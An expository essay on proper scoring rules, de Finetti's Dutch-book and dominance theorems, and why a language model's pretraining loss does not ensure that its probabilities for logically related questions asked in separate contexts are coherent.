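# Proper scoring rules and Dutch-book coherence of language model probabilities

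## Probabilities, bets and the question about language models

A language model is a computer program that takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to each way the text might continue. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models, and users often ask them for a different kind of probability, such as the chance of a flood, a divorce or a fall in share prices. Andrews and Sarkar point out in *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) that users may implicitly trust these forecasts to come from one coherent picture of the world.

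Language models' training gives a theoretical reason to expect their probabilities to be consistent. Developers train the models with a penalty that belongs to a family called proper scoring rules, and a classical theorem shows that these rules penalise probabilities that contradict one another. The penalty might make a model's answers to separate but logically related questions consistent, or it might work only on text like the training text. It might not affect what a model chooses, as opposed to what it predicts.

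### How a language model assigns probabilities

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A model's context is the text it receives before it predicts the next token. For any context, the model computes a number between 0 and 1 for every token in its vocabulary, and these numbers sum to 1. After "Paris is the capital of", a good model puts nearly all the probability on "France".

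To generate text, software draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, illustrate this loop with the question of who directed *Fight Club*. The first draw might give "David" and the second "Fincher". The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities at each step. If "David" has probability 0.9, and "Fincher" has probability 0.95 after "David", then "David Fincher" has probability 0.855. The model assigns a probability to a string of tokens of any length in the same way.

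The probabilities depend on the model's parameters, which in a large model are hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers. Pretraining sets these numbers by running the model over an enormous collection of text. At each position, the training program computes a penalty equal to minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection. The result is a base model, which has learned only to predict text.

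Most people never use a base model. Developers put it through post-training, which usually begins with worked examples of instructions and good responses, under the same logarithmic penalty. The objective then changes to increasing a reward based on people's ratings of the model's outputs or on a program's checks. Wagner and Abend (2025) note in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* that, in the simplest setting, the model that receives the most reward puts all its probability on the single best-rated response. In practice, developers add a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained model, which limits this concentration.

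### Credences and Dutch books

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. A set of credences is coherent if a single probability distribution fits them all. For instance, credences in a proposition and its negation must sum to 1, and the credence in "rain and wind" must not exceed the credence in "rain".

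The traditional argument against incoherence uses bets. The philosopher Hajek treats a credence as a price, so having credence ½ in heads means valuing a ticket that pays $1 on heads at $0.50. Suppose two teams play a match that cannot end in a draw, and someone has credence 0.6 in a home win and 0.5 in an away win. A bettor sells this person a ticket that pays $1 on a home win for $0.60 and another that pays $1 on an away win for $0.50. The person has paid $1.10 and exactly one ticket will pay out, so they lose $0.10 whoever wins.

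Such a set of bets is a Dutch book. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains that each bet in a Dutch book is fair by the person's own credences, and the sure loss comes only from the combination. Prices that are too low also guarantee the person a loss. At 0.4 and 0.5, the bettor would buy both tickets for 0.90 and collect 1.00.

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti proved the general result in the 1930s. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) states it for any finite collection of events: no Dutch book exists against a set of probabilities if and only if those probabilities extend to a full probability distribution. Coherence can therefore be tested before the outcomes are known, using only the stated probabilities and the logical relations between the events.

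The size of the sure loss also measures incoherence. Andrews and Sarkar use the arbitrage profit, which is the largest profit a bettor can guarantee per unit of total stake, where a ticket's stake is the amount it pays out. In the football example, the bettor sells two tickets, each with a stake of 1.00, and gains 0.10, so the arbitrage profit is 0.05. This equals the distance to the nearest coherent prices, 0.55 and 0.45, which each differ from the original price by 0.05.

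When applied to people, the Dutch-book argument assumes that their credences fix the prices at which they would really bet, which is open to doubt. Andrews and Sarkar treat a language model's probabilities as prices, and use the profit from betting against them to measure inconsistency. This doesn't require assuming that the model, which has no money to lose, would bet.

### Scoring a forecast

A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a probability forecast once the outcome is known. It is proper if forecasters minimise their expected penalty by reporting the probability they hold, and strictly proper if every other report has a higher expected penalty. Some natural-looking penalties are not proper. The teaching notes *Proper Scoring Rules* (2026) compare three penalties: the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not); the square of that difference,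 known as the Brier score; and the log loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to what happened. For a forecaster who thinks rain has a probability of 0.7, the expected penalties are as follows.

| Reported chance of rain | Absolute difference | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 0.7 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

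Under the absolute difference penalty, the forecaster does best by claiming to be certain of rain. The other two penalties are lowest at the honest report of 0.7. Log loss is also the penalty used in pretraining, where the outcome is the next token. Its average over tokens is called cross-entropy loss.

Coherence is a much weaker requirement than accuracy. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that all stock prices will rise by precisely 150%. This forecaster is coherent because assigning probability 1 to every event that includes that outcome, and 0 to every other event, gives a valid probability distribution. No bettor can guarantee a profit against them, though almost any bettor would make one. Unlike coherence, log loss depends on what happens, and it would be infinite if prices did anything else.

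Incoherent probabilities can also be more accurate than coherent ones. Someone who gives a fair coin a 0.52 chance of heads and a 0.50 chance of tails is open to a Dutch book, but forecasts far better than someone who is certain of heads. A model can therefore reduce its loss a good deal by learning about the world while some incoherence remains.

Calibration is a third property, and is easily confused with coherence. Forecasts are calibrated if events given a probability of 70% happen 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) explains that the logarithmic penalty favours calibration because it pushes a model's probabilities towards the frequencies in the training data. But Matta, Naphade and Zou, in *Rethinking LLM Confidence*, object that calibrated forecasts can be trivially incoherent. For example, suppose a model is asked whether each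 horse in a four-horse race will win and whether it will lose, and answers 50% to all eight questions. Exactly four of the eight statements will be true, so the answers are perfectly calibrated, yet the four chances of winning add up to 200%.

### Three meanings of "the model's probability"

Researchers use "a model's probabilities" to mean at least three quantities, which can all have different values for a coin that lands heads 60% of the time. Asking whether a model's probabilities are coherent therefore requires specifying which quantity is meant.

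One is the probability of a string of text. Given "I tossed the coin and it landed on", a model assigns a probability to "heads" that reflects how often writers put that word there. Wagner and Abend report that models lean towards heads because the word is more common than "tails" in the training text. They also cite a finding that models describe bananas as green too often, presumably because people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A model that predicts text well will reproduce these patterns, so it might assign "heads" a probability of 80% here.

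Another is the relative probability of "yes" and "no" after a question. *Are Language Models Rational?* (Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, 2024) proposes this as a model's credence. The model is asked "Is it the case that p?", and its credence is the total probability of all the ways to agree, divided by the total for agreeing and disagreeing. If the ways to agree have a combined probability of 0.45 and the ways to disagree 0.15, the credence is 0.75, and the remaining 0.40, spread over evasions and irrelevant words, is ignored. Keeling and Street object that some of the ignored replies, such as "probably" or "unsure", also express an attitude to the proposition, and that rewording the question can change the result. Also, if training rewards correct answers, the best reply to "Will the coin land heads?" is always "yes", so the ratio should approach 100% even in a model that has the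 coin's bias exactly right.

The last is a percentage the model writes out, such as "60%". Wagner and Abend consider this the only one of the three meant to give the probability of an event. But it is still generated text. The model could have written other figures, each with its own probability, and the percentages it writes for a list of exclusive outcomes need not sum to 100. With the yes-and-no ratio, the probabilities of the two answers to a single question sum to 1 by construction, but the probability of "yes" to a question about rain and the probability of "yes" to a separate question about no rain need not.

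Pretraining directly scores only the probability a model gives to text. It affects the yes-and-no ratio where the training text contains a similar question followed by an answer. It treats a written percentage like any other string, so the penalty depends on how well the model predicted the figure the writer put down, not on whether the event took place.

An elicited probability is a number obtained in either of the last two ways under a given prompt. Researchers have not settled whether it expresses a belief. Keeling and Street find it plausible that language models have credences but regard the evidence as inconclusive. Hofweber and colleagues doubt that base models have beliefs, because their training aims at matching text rather than at truth, but they allow that post-training for truthfulness could give them beliefs. De Finetti's test applies to the numbers themselves, so it works whether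 or not they express beliefs.

### From the training loss to coherent answers

The case for expecting coherence has three steps.

1. The pretraining loss is a strictly proper scoring rule. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, show that its expected value is lowest only when the model's probabilities for text equal the true ones.
2. Proper scoring rules penalise incoherence: for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set scores better however things turn out.
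3. Training lowers the loss, so trained models should be coherent.

The philosopher Goldstein also starts from the fact that these systems predict the next word, but reaches the opposite conclusion. *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational* argues that a next-word predictor's probabilistic predictions are guaranteed to be incoherent and its preferences guaranteed to be exploitable.

The three-step argument is weakest where it moves from text to answers. Steps one and two concern the forecasts that the loss scores, which are next-token forecasts in training contexts, but the conclusion concerns answers to whatever people later ask. Two users might ask about the same share price in separate conversations, one whether it will rise and the other whether it will not, in words that appear nowhere in the training text. Dragonevskiy (2026), in *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, observes that the loss never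 scores one proposition across two contexts. The two answers will be coherent only if the model generalises from its training, which the theorem does not guarantee. Andrews and Sarkar found some incoherence in all fifteen of the recent models they tested.

The argument also does not cover preferences. A scoring rule evaluates probabilities, and a person whose probabilities are flawless may still prefer tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea. Starting with tea, this person will pay a penny to swap it for juice, another to swap the juice for coffee and a third to get back to tea, ending up with the original drink and three pence less. Economists call such a series of trades a money pump. Andrews therefore tests preferences separately from probabilities, with a different theorem and different data. De Finetti's result applies to the probabilities a model states, while the test for preferences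 uses the model's choices as prices and budgets change.

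## Why a proper score penalises incoherence, and by how much

De Finetti proved that no Dutch book can be made against a set of betting prices if and only if the prices are consistent with a probability distribution. Proper scoring rules involve no bets, but the geometry behind this result also explains why they penalise incoherence. It also gives two measures of how incoherent a forecast is, which differ sharply when the contradictions are small.

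### Coherent forecasts as a region

Let E be "it will rain tomorrow afternoon" and F be "it will rain tomorrow", so that E implies F. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the possible truth assignments for the pair (E, F) are (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0, 0), but not (1, 0). A forecast for the two events is a point in a square, with the credence in E on one axis and the credence in F on the other. The three possible assignments are corners of the square and form a triangle.

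A probability distribution over the three cases produces credences that are a weighted average of these corners. For example, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 give a credence of 0.6 in E and 0.9 in F. The weighted averages of the corners are exactly the points of the triangle, so these points are the coherent forecasts. With more events, the space has more dimensions and the triangle becomes the convex hull of the possible truth assignments, which is the set of all their weighted averages. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Seiringer and colleagues, 2007) credits this description of coherence to de Finetti.

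His theorem about bets follows from it. If a forecast lies in the hull, it is a weighted average of the possible cases. Under those weights, any collection of bets at the forecast's prices has an average profit of zero, so it cannot make a profit in every case. If the forecast lies outside the hull, a straight line (or a flat surface, in higher dimensions) separates it from the hull, and the direction perpendicular to that line or surface gives the stakes of a Dutch book.

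Suppose someone has a credence of 0.95 that it will rain tomorrow afternoon (E) and 0.55 that it will rain at all tomorrow (F). A bettor charges this person $0.95 for a ticket that pays $1 if E happens, and gives them $0.55 for a ticket that pays $1 if F happens, gaining $0.40. If E happens, F does too, so the bettor pays $1 on the first ticket and collects $1 on the second. The bettor therefore keeps at least $0.40, and makes $1.40 if it rains tomorrow but not in the afternoon.

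### The dominance theorem

According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, de Finetti worried that if coherence were defined through bets, people might adjust their announced prices based on what they expect their opponent to think. He therefore proposed a second test that needs no opponent. Each forecast receives a squared-error penalty, and a set of forecasts fails if another set dominates it, meaning that the other set would have a lower total penalty in every possible case. De Finetti proved that a set of forecasts fails this test exactly when it fails the betting test.

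Predd and colleagues extended this from squared error to a whole class of penalties. Their theorem concerns a finite list of events. A continuous, strictly proper scoring rule is applied to each event separately, and the penalties are added up. The theorem has two halves:

- For every incoherent forecast, some coherent forecast has a strictly lower penalty however the events turn out.
- For a coherent forecast, no other forecast does at least as well in every case.

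The statistician Dennis Lindley had published a related result in 1982, but it required transforming the forecasts before testing them for coherence. The newer theorem applies to the forecasts themselves.

The forecast of 0.95 for E and 0.55 for F is an example from Predd and colleagues, who compare it with the coherent forecast (0.6, 0.9). The table also includes (0.75, 0.75), the point of the triangle nearest to the incoherent forecast. All the penalties are Brier scores, summed over the two events.

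| What happens | Incoherent (0.95, 0.55) | Nearest coherent (0.75, 0.75) | Another coherent (0.6, 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| E and F | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| F only | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Neither | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both coherent forecasts score better than the incoherent one in every row. The nearest coherent forecast improves on it by 0.08, 0.48 and 0.08. The smallest improvement, 0.08, equals the squared distance between these two forecasts, since each credence moves by 0.2. The forecast (0.6, 0.9) does much better if only F happens, but its smallest improvement is just 0.035.

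### Proof by projection

Under the Brier score, the penalty in each case is the squared distance from the forecast to the corner for that case. Moving from a point outside a convex region to its nearest point brings you closer to every point in the region, including all its corners. This proves the first half of the theorem for the Brier score.

Other scores need a substitute for squared distance. Predd and colleagues use the Bregman divergence, which they construct from the score itself.

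1. Let φ(x) be minus the expected penalty of a forecaster who holds probability x and reports it honestly. This is x² − x for the Brier score and x ln x + (1 − x) ln(1 − x) for log loss. Strict propriety makes the curve bend upwards everywhere. The penalty for reporting x is minus the height of the tangent drawn at x, measured above the outcome, 0 or 1.
2. The divergence d(y, x) is the height of the curve at y above the tangent drawn at x. It is zero if x and y are equal and positive otherwise. For several events, the divergences add up. A forecast f then has a penalty of d(v, f) in the case with corner v, plus a constant that doesn't depend on f. The constant is zero for both the Brier score and log loss.
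3. Let f be an incoherent forecast and g its projection, the point of the hull with the smallest d(g, f). Moving g slightly towards any other point y of the hull cannot reduce the divergence, because g already minimises it. Writing out the rate of change turns this into the inequality d(y, f) ≥ d(y, g) + d(g, f).
4. Now let y be each corner in turn. In every case, g has a lower penalty than f by at least d(g, f), which is positive because f lies outside the hull.

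For the second half, suppose f is coherent and some g does at least as well in every case, so that d(v, g) ≤ d(v, f) at every corner v. The difference between the two sides is linear in v, so the inequality also holds at every weighted average of the corners. Because f is coherent, it is one of those averages. Hence d(f, g) ≤ d(f, f) = 0, and g must equal f.

Log loss needs extra care because it is infinite when an event with a forecast of 0 happens. Predd and colleagues handle such forecasts in a separate step, and the theorem still holds.

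The divergence is squared distance for the Brier score and the Kullback–Leibler divergence for log loss. The latter measures the expected extra log loss from forecasting x when the true probability is y. In *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs*, Hess and Levine (2024) measure incoherence by the divergence to the projection, because the forecaster can guarantee a gain of that size without learning anything about the world. No replacement can guarantee a larger gain. If the cases are weighted by the probabilities behind g, the average gain from any replacement h is d(g, f) − d(g, h), so its smallest gain cannot exceed d(g, f).

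The projection depends on the score. Under log loss, the nearest coherent forecast to (0.95, 0.55) is about (0.83, 0.83), and switching to it guarantees a gain of 0.27. But under the Brier score, the same switch would raise the penalty from 1.205 to 1.37 if neither event happened. So the theorem guarantees that some coherent forecast dominates the original under each score, but a forecast that dominates under one score need not do so under another.

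### Incoherence as a bettor's profit

The arbitrage profit comes from a linear program, an optimisation problem with a linear objective and linear constraints. The bettor chooses a stake bᵢ for each event, which is negative for a bet against it. If pᵢ is the forecast and vᵢ is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the bettor's profit is the sum of bᵢ(vᵢ − pᵢ). The program maximises the smallest profit across the possible cases, with the absolute stakes adding up to no more than 1.

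Every linear program has a dual, a second problem with the same optimal value. Andrews and Sarkar show that the dual here is a search for the nearest coherent forecast, where distance is the largest gap on any single event.

If the probabilities in a given coherent forecast were the true ones, the bettor's expected profit would be the sum, over the events, of each stake times the gap between the true probability and the price. A bettor with one unit to stake would maximise this by staking it all on the event with the largest gap. The guaranteed profit can't exceed the expected profit, so each coherent forecast's largest gap from the prices is an upper bound on the guaranteed profit. By the minimax theorem, a standard result in game theory, the bettor can achieve the smallest of these bounds.

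In the rain example, the bettor makes $0.40 on two $1 tickets, or 0.20 per unit of stake. The dual gives the same answer, because the nearest coherent forecast (0.75, 0.75) is 0.20 away on each event.

Andrews and Sarkar give an example from a language model's forecasts of share returns. The model gave probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833 to two adjoining ranges, which add up to 0.7833, but gave 0.8167 to the return falling in either of them. A bettor who buys a third of a ticket on each separate range and sells a third of a ticket on the combined range makes 0.0111 whatever the return. Equivalently, the three numbers become coherent if the first two each rise by 0.0111 and the third falls by 0.0111. Rounding to four decimal places moves a probability by at most 0.00005, so by the same equivalence it can create at most that much profit on its own.

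#### The difficulty of checking everything

Andrews notes that a computer can solve the linear program in time polynomial in the number of events and possible cases. However, the number of cases can be enormous. Thirty logically unrelated statements have over a billion combinations of truth and falsehood, and questions about compounds of those statements may depend on all of them.

Checking full coherence is NP-complete in general, so nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for it. For example, if someone assigns probability 1 to every formula on a list, their credences are coherent exactly when all the formulas can be true together. Deciding whether they can is the satisfiability problem, the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

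Checks on small groups of statements are much easier. Dragonevskiy considers bettors who can combine at most a fixed number of statements, and shows that a computer can find their best profit in polynomial time. These bettors can miss a contradiction that is spread over a larger group. Suppose someone gives each of three candidates for one job a 0.4 chance of getting it. A bettor limited to two statements would find nothing to exploit, because any two of these chances add up to 0.8, even though all three add up to 1.2.

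Dragonevskiy proves that moving a forecast to the nearest one that satisfies some of the coherence constraints always improves its Brier score, even if other contradictions remain.

Dragonevskiy also concludes that any agent with limited computing power can be coherent only up to some level, but this doesn't follow from the difficulty of checking coherence alone. An agent could pick one truth assignment for the basic statements, use it to work out the truth value of any compound, and answer 1 for true and 0 for false. Its answers would take little compute and be perfectly coherent, though mostly useless as forecasts. It is hard to stay coherent while also respecting evidence, known logical constraints and real uncertainty.

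### Incoherence as avoidable log loss

*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures incoherence by treating the forecaster's probabilities as the opening prices of an automated market maker, a program that adjusts its prices as people trade. A trader who moves the price of a statement from p to q receives ln q − ln p if the statement is true, and ln(1 − q) − ln(1 − p) if it is false. These amounts equal the reductions in log loss from forecasting q instead of p. The trader's largest guaranteed profit is therefore the guaranteed gain in log score, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the projection.

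For a proposition and its negation, the gain has an exact formula. Let a be the credence in the proposition and b the credence in its negation. The guaranteed gain is

−2 ln( √(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b) ).

To derive the formula, we replace the pair with coherent credences p and 1 − p. The log loss then falls by 2 ln p − ln(a(1 − b)) if the proposition is true, and by 2 ln(1 − p) − ln((1 − a)b) if it is false. Raising p increases the first amount and reduces the second, so the smaller of the two is largest when they are equal. Solving for that p gives the formula. For the pair (0.5, 0.6), the best replacement is approximately (0.45, 0.55).

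The arbitrage profit for such a pair is simply half the distance between a + b and 1. The two measures compare as follows.

| Credences in a proposition and its negation | Arbitrage profit | Guaranteed gain in log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.6 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 and 0.51 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.057 |

Between the first row and the second, the excess over 1 and the bettor's profit both shrink by a factor of ten, but the gain in log score shrinks by a factor of a hundred. For small contradictions, Hess and Levine approximate this gain as (a + b − 1)² divided by 1 − (a − b)². The gain in log score is thus quadratic in the size of the contradiction, while the bettor's profit is linear.

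The penalty for incoherence is quadratic because the score is proper. The expected penalty is lowest at the honest report, so the curve is flat there and small departures add almost nothing. The slope also shrinks with the contradiction, which weakens the pull towards coherence. Log loss therefore barely penalises small incoherence that a bettor can still exploit.

Improving accuracy often lowers the expected loss far more than repairing incoherence does. In the earlier table of penalties, moving the reported chance of rain from 0.5 to the correct 0.7 reduces the expected log loss by about 0.08, roughly 800 times the guaranteed gain from repairing the pair (0.5, 0.51).

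The third row shows another difference. Paleka and colleagues point out that a linear measure treats the pairs (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01) alike, because both sums differ from 1 by 0.1. Log loss penalises the second pair more than five times as heavily. Near 0 and 1, a small change in probability changes the odds greatly. For example, an event with a probability of 0.11 is eleven times as likely as one with a probability of 0.01.

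If a forecaster has the same contradiction on two unrelated topics, the arbitrage profit is no higher than for one, because the bettor must divide a fixed total stake between them, but the gain in log score doubles. A very large number of tiny contradictions could therefore add up to a substantial log loss.

Log loss penalises small contradictions only lightly, and whether that is a fault depends on the purpose. Paleka and colleagues give the example of an election model that puts a candidate at 48% on one run and 50% on another. They see no reason to discard the model for such noise, so a measure that hardly registers it suits their purpose. It is much less suitable for someone who will take bets at the stated prices.

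### Continuity, additivity and weights

The theorem's full conclusion requires strict propriety. A rule that gave every forecast a penalty of zero would be proper, since an honest forecast would never receive a larger penalty than a dishonest one, but no forecast could strictly beat another. If a rule is proper but not strictly proper, Predd and colleagues can guarantee only that some coherent forecast does at least as well as the incoherent one in every case.

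They left open whether the theorem also holds for scores with jumps. Schervish and colleagues showed that it does not, using a strictly proper score that adds 0.5 to the squared error when a forecast falls on the wrong side of one half. A forecast of exactly one half gets the extra penalty if the event happens. Suppose someone gives 0.6 to an event and 0.7 to its negation. The total penalty is 1.15 if the event happens and 0.95 if it does not. The coherent forecast (0.5, 0.5) is penalised 1.0 in both cases, so it does worse than the incoherent forecast if the event does not happen. Any other coherent forecast puts both credences on the wrong side of one half in one of the two cases, and its penalty there exceeds 1.5.

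No coherent forecast dominates (0.6, 0.7), but the incoherent forecast (0.55, 0.65) does, with penalties of 1.125 and 0.925 in the two possible outcomes. Schervish and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, some forecast always dominates an incoherent one, provided that forecasters may also choose their numbers at random. When the score has jumps, though, the dominating forecast may itself be incoherent.

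Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, found the weakest condition that can replace continuity. When there are two possible cases, each coherent forecast has a score in each case, and the pair can be plotted as a point. For scores that are always finite, the condition is essentially that these points leave no gap along the edge of the region that faces better scores. A jump in the score can open such a gap, and if an incoherent forecast's scores fall in it, there may be no coherent forecast that scores better in both cases. Some discontinuous scores leave no gap, so they still satisfy the condition. Log loss is continuous, so it avoids the problem.

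The theorem does not need additivity, the assumption that the total penalty is a sum over events. Richard Pettigrew announced a version without it, but his proof was flawed. Michael Nielsen and Alexander Pruss each found a correct one. The proof in Pruss (2021), *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, works directly with scores instead of distances. Suppose no mixture of coherent forecasts' scores beats a given incoherent forecast in every case. Then a flat surface separates the mixtures from all the scores that would beat the incoherent forecast. The direction of that surface defines a probability distribution under which the incoherent forecast has an expected penalty no higher than any coherent forecast's. Strict propriety rules this out, because using the distribution itself as the forecast must give a lower expected penalty than any other forecast. So some mixture beats the incoherent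 forecast in every case, and continuity ensures that a single coherent forecast does at least as well as the mixture.

Predd and colleagues allow a different strictly proper rule for each event, so some events can count more than others, but the weights affect the size of the penalty. If the Brier score counts a proposition and its negation equally, replacing the pair (0.5, 0.6) with a coherent pair can guarantee a gain of 0.005. If the negation counts for only a hundredth as much as the proposition, the guaranteed gain falls to about 0.0001, because a forecaster can leave almost all of the error in the negation, which hardly affects the score. If the score doesn't cover a question at all, the question's weight is zero and the guarantee disappears.

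### Hajek's objection to Dutch books

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces the Dutch-book argument to Frank Ramsey's essay "Truth and Probability", where he mentioned it only in passing. Philosophers have since disagreed about what he meant to show and about whether vulnerability to a Dutch book shows that anything is wrong with someone's beliefs, though they don't dispute the mathematics.

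Hajek objects that incoherence also makes a sure gain possible. In the football example, the person loses $0.10 by buying both tickets at their own prices, but would gain $0.10 by selling both. If a possible sure loss counts against their credences, a possible sure gain would seem to count in favour of them.

His own repair is to consider every bet that the person regards as fair or better, not just those that are exactly fair. Coherent people also accept some bets that guarantee them a gain, such as a free ticket, so the possibility of a sure gain no longer distinguishes incoherent people, but the possibility of a sure loss still does.

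This repair doesn't answer Hajek's further objection that losing money in a contrived situation is a practical problem, which doesn't show that the person's beliefs are defective as beliefs. Some philosophers reply that the Dutch book merely reveals a contradiction, because the person has put two different values on the same thing. The football fan, for example, values a pair of tickets at $1.10 even though the pair is certain to pay $1.

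The dominance theorem answers both objections more directly. It concerns closeness to the truth rather than money, so the argument does not depend on inferring a defect in belief from a practical defect. There is also no matching argument in favour of incoherence, because the theorem's second half shows that no incoherent forecast dominates a coherent one.

### Norton's objection to the choice of score

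The philosopher John Norton argues in *Circularity in the Scoring Rule Vindication of Probabilities* (2017) that the dominance theorem assumes what it is supposed to prove. He replaces the square in the Brier score with other powers and checks which forecasts dominate. With three or more exclusive outcomes, even an exponent of 2.01 or 1.99 makes the dominating forecasts incoherent. Their credences add up to more than 1 when the exponent is above 2, and to less than 1 when it is between 1 and 2.

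Larger changes to the exponent have larger effects. With 28 exclusive outcomes and an exponent of 4, the best equal credences are ¼ each, which add up to 7. With an exponent of 1, the absolute difference penalty, a forecaster facing at least three outcomes can always improve the score by lowering every credence by the same amount, as long as none has reached zero.

With an exponent of 2.01 and three outcomes, the best equal credences add up to about 1.005 instead of 1, so a score very close to the Brier score still favours forecasts very close to coherent ones. But Norton's main point doesn't depend on small changes to the exponent. Strictly proper scores are a narrow class that statisticians designed to reward honest reports of probabilities. Once someone has chosen the penalty for events that do not happen, strict propriety determines the penalty for events that do, up to a constant. Norton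 argues that considering only scores built for probabilities begs the question if the aim is to show that rational credences must be probabilities.

Defenders of the argument have tried to justify the restriction independently. The philosopher James M. Joyce holds that a measure of accuracy should not rule out in advance probabilistic credences that are plainly reasonable, such as 1/6 for each face of a fair die. He also holds that people should not expect some other set of credences to be more accurate than their own, since they would then have a reason to switch without new evidence. Together, these requirements lead to strict propriety. Norton replies that these requirements privilege probabilities over every other kind of credence, and that this privilege is enough to produce the conclusion.

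He also objects to additivity. Suppose one set of five credences has an inaccuracy of 0.1 on each, and another has 0.01 on four and 0.46 on the fifth. Both total 0.5, so they are equally inaccurate under an additive measure, but someone might reasonably consider a single large error worse, or better, than five moderate ones. The proofs by Nielsen and Pruss avoid this objection because they don't assume additivity. They still assume strict propriety, so the main objection, circularity, remains.

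That objection is strong against the claim that everyone's credences ought to be probabilities, but much weaker against a claim about what a given penalty rewards. Norton accepts that strictly proper scores are unobjectionable when the purpose is to elicit or assess probabilities. In pretraining, developers have already chosen log loss, and the theorem describes a consequence of that choice, which is that contradictory forecasts of the events it scores incur avoidable loss. Norton's calculations show that this consequence depends on the penalty. Training a forecaster on absolute error, with three or more exclusive outcomes, could reward incoherence.

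## What the pretraining loss scores and what it leaves unscored

Log loss penalises contradictory forecasts of the events it scores. In pretraining, those events are the next tokens of a text, and a language model's forecasts of text cannot contradict one another, even before training. Contradictions appear only when someone interprets the model's probabilities of text as probabilities of facts.

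### One distribution over strings

Multiplying token probabilities, as in the *Fight Club* example, follows the chain rule of probability:

p(x₁, x₂, …, x_T) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_T | x₁, …, x_{T−1}).

A language model uses this formula to build a distribution. Its network computes the factors on the right, and their product defines the probability on the left. The last step turns the network's raw outputs into positive numbers that sum to 1, so the factors are valid probabilities whatever the parameters are.

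A toy model with two tokens, a and b, writes strings of length two. It gives a probability of 0.6 to a at the start, 0.5 to a after an a, and 0.9 to a after a b. The strings aa, ab, ba and bb then have probabilities 0.30, 0.30, 0.36 and 0.04, which sum to 1. The probabilities of the two strings that begin with a sum to 0.6, which matches the probability of a at the start. Any other choice of the model's three probabilities would also give four string probabilities that sum to 1. The same is true for strings up to any fixed length, the setting of *Large Language Models* (2026), because summing over the last token removes the last factor in the string's probability, summing over the token before it removes the next, and so on until only 1 is left.

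If a model has no maximum length, it can assign some probability to strings that never end. Suppose a model ends its text with probability 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. The chance that it never stops is then one half, so the probabilities of all finite strings add up to only 0.5. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) reserves the term "language model" for distributions whose finite strings have a total probability of 1. In the example, the other half belongs to endless strings, so the model still defines a single distribution over finite and endless strings together.

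The probability of any event about the text, such as "the third word is *rain*", is the total probability of the strings in which it happens. Nobody can make a Dutch book out of bets on such events at the model's prices, even if the network's parameters are random. The loss therefore only selects among coherent distributions over strings, favouring those that fit the training text.

The network's design makes its token probabilities sum to 1, which the loss could not do alone. Shao and colleagues call the log score local because it depends only on the probability of the token that occurred. A network whose outputs did not have to sum to 1 could therefore give every token a probability of 1 and never incur a penalty. The dominance theorem avoids this problem because its penalty also covers the events that did not happen.

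### From strings to propositions

Suppose a model answers "yes" with probability 0.7 to "Will it rain in Oslo tomorrow?" and with probability 0.6 to "Will it stay dry in Oslo tomorrow?", and answers "no" the rest of the time. If we treat these probabilities as credences, they are incoherent because they add up to 1.3 instead of 1.

The same numbers are coherent as forecasts of text. One is the probability of "yes" among strings that begin with the rain question, and the other is the probability of "yes" among strings that begin with the dry question. No string begins with both, so every pair of numbers between 0 and 1 fits some distribution over strings. Rain and dry weather exclude each other, but this connects the two answers only through the meaning of the questions, which the chain rule does not involve.

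Richardson, Anderson and colleagues (2026) give a similar example in *From Token Probabilities to Semantic Constraints*. A training text might show that "alcohol" is a sensible completion of "When driving, it is not safe to drink". The loss at that position does not indicate that "alcohol" should be unlikely after "When driving, it is safe to drink".

### The loss, context by context

The gap is easy to see once the average loss is written out. Let w(c) be the frequency of context c, meaning the share of all training predictions that the model makes in that context. Let q_c be the distribution of the next token in the training text after c, and p_c the model's distribution. Shao and colleagues show that the expected loss splits into a separate expected score for each context. For log loss, each of these splits again into two parts:

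average loss = Σ w(c) · H(q_c) + Σ w(c) · D(q_c ‖ p_c).

H is the entropy, the loss that even a perfect predictor would incur because text is partly unpredictable. Training can reduce only D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence of p_c from q_c.

Each term in the second sum involves one context. The rain and dry questions each contribute one divergence with its own weight. No term contains the sum of the two "yes" probabilities or any other comparison between them, so changing the model's answer to the rain question does not change its penalty on the dry question.

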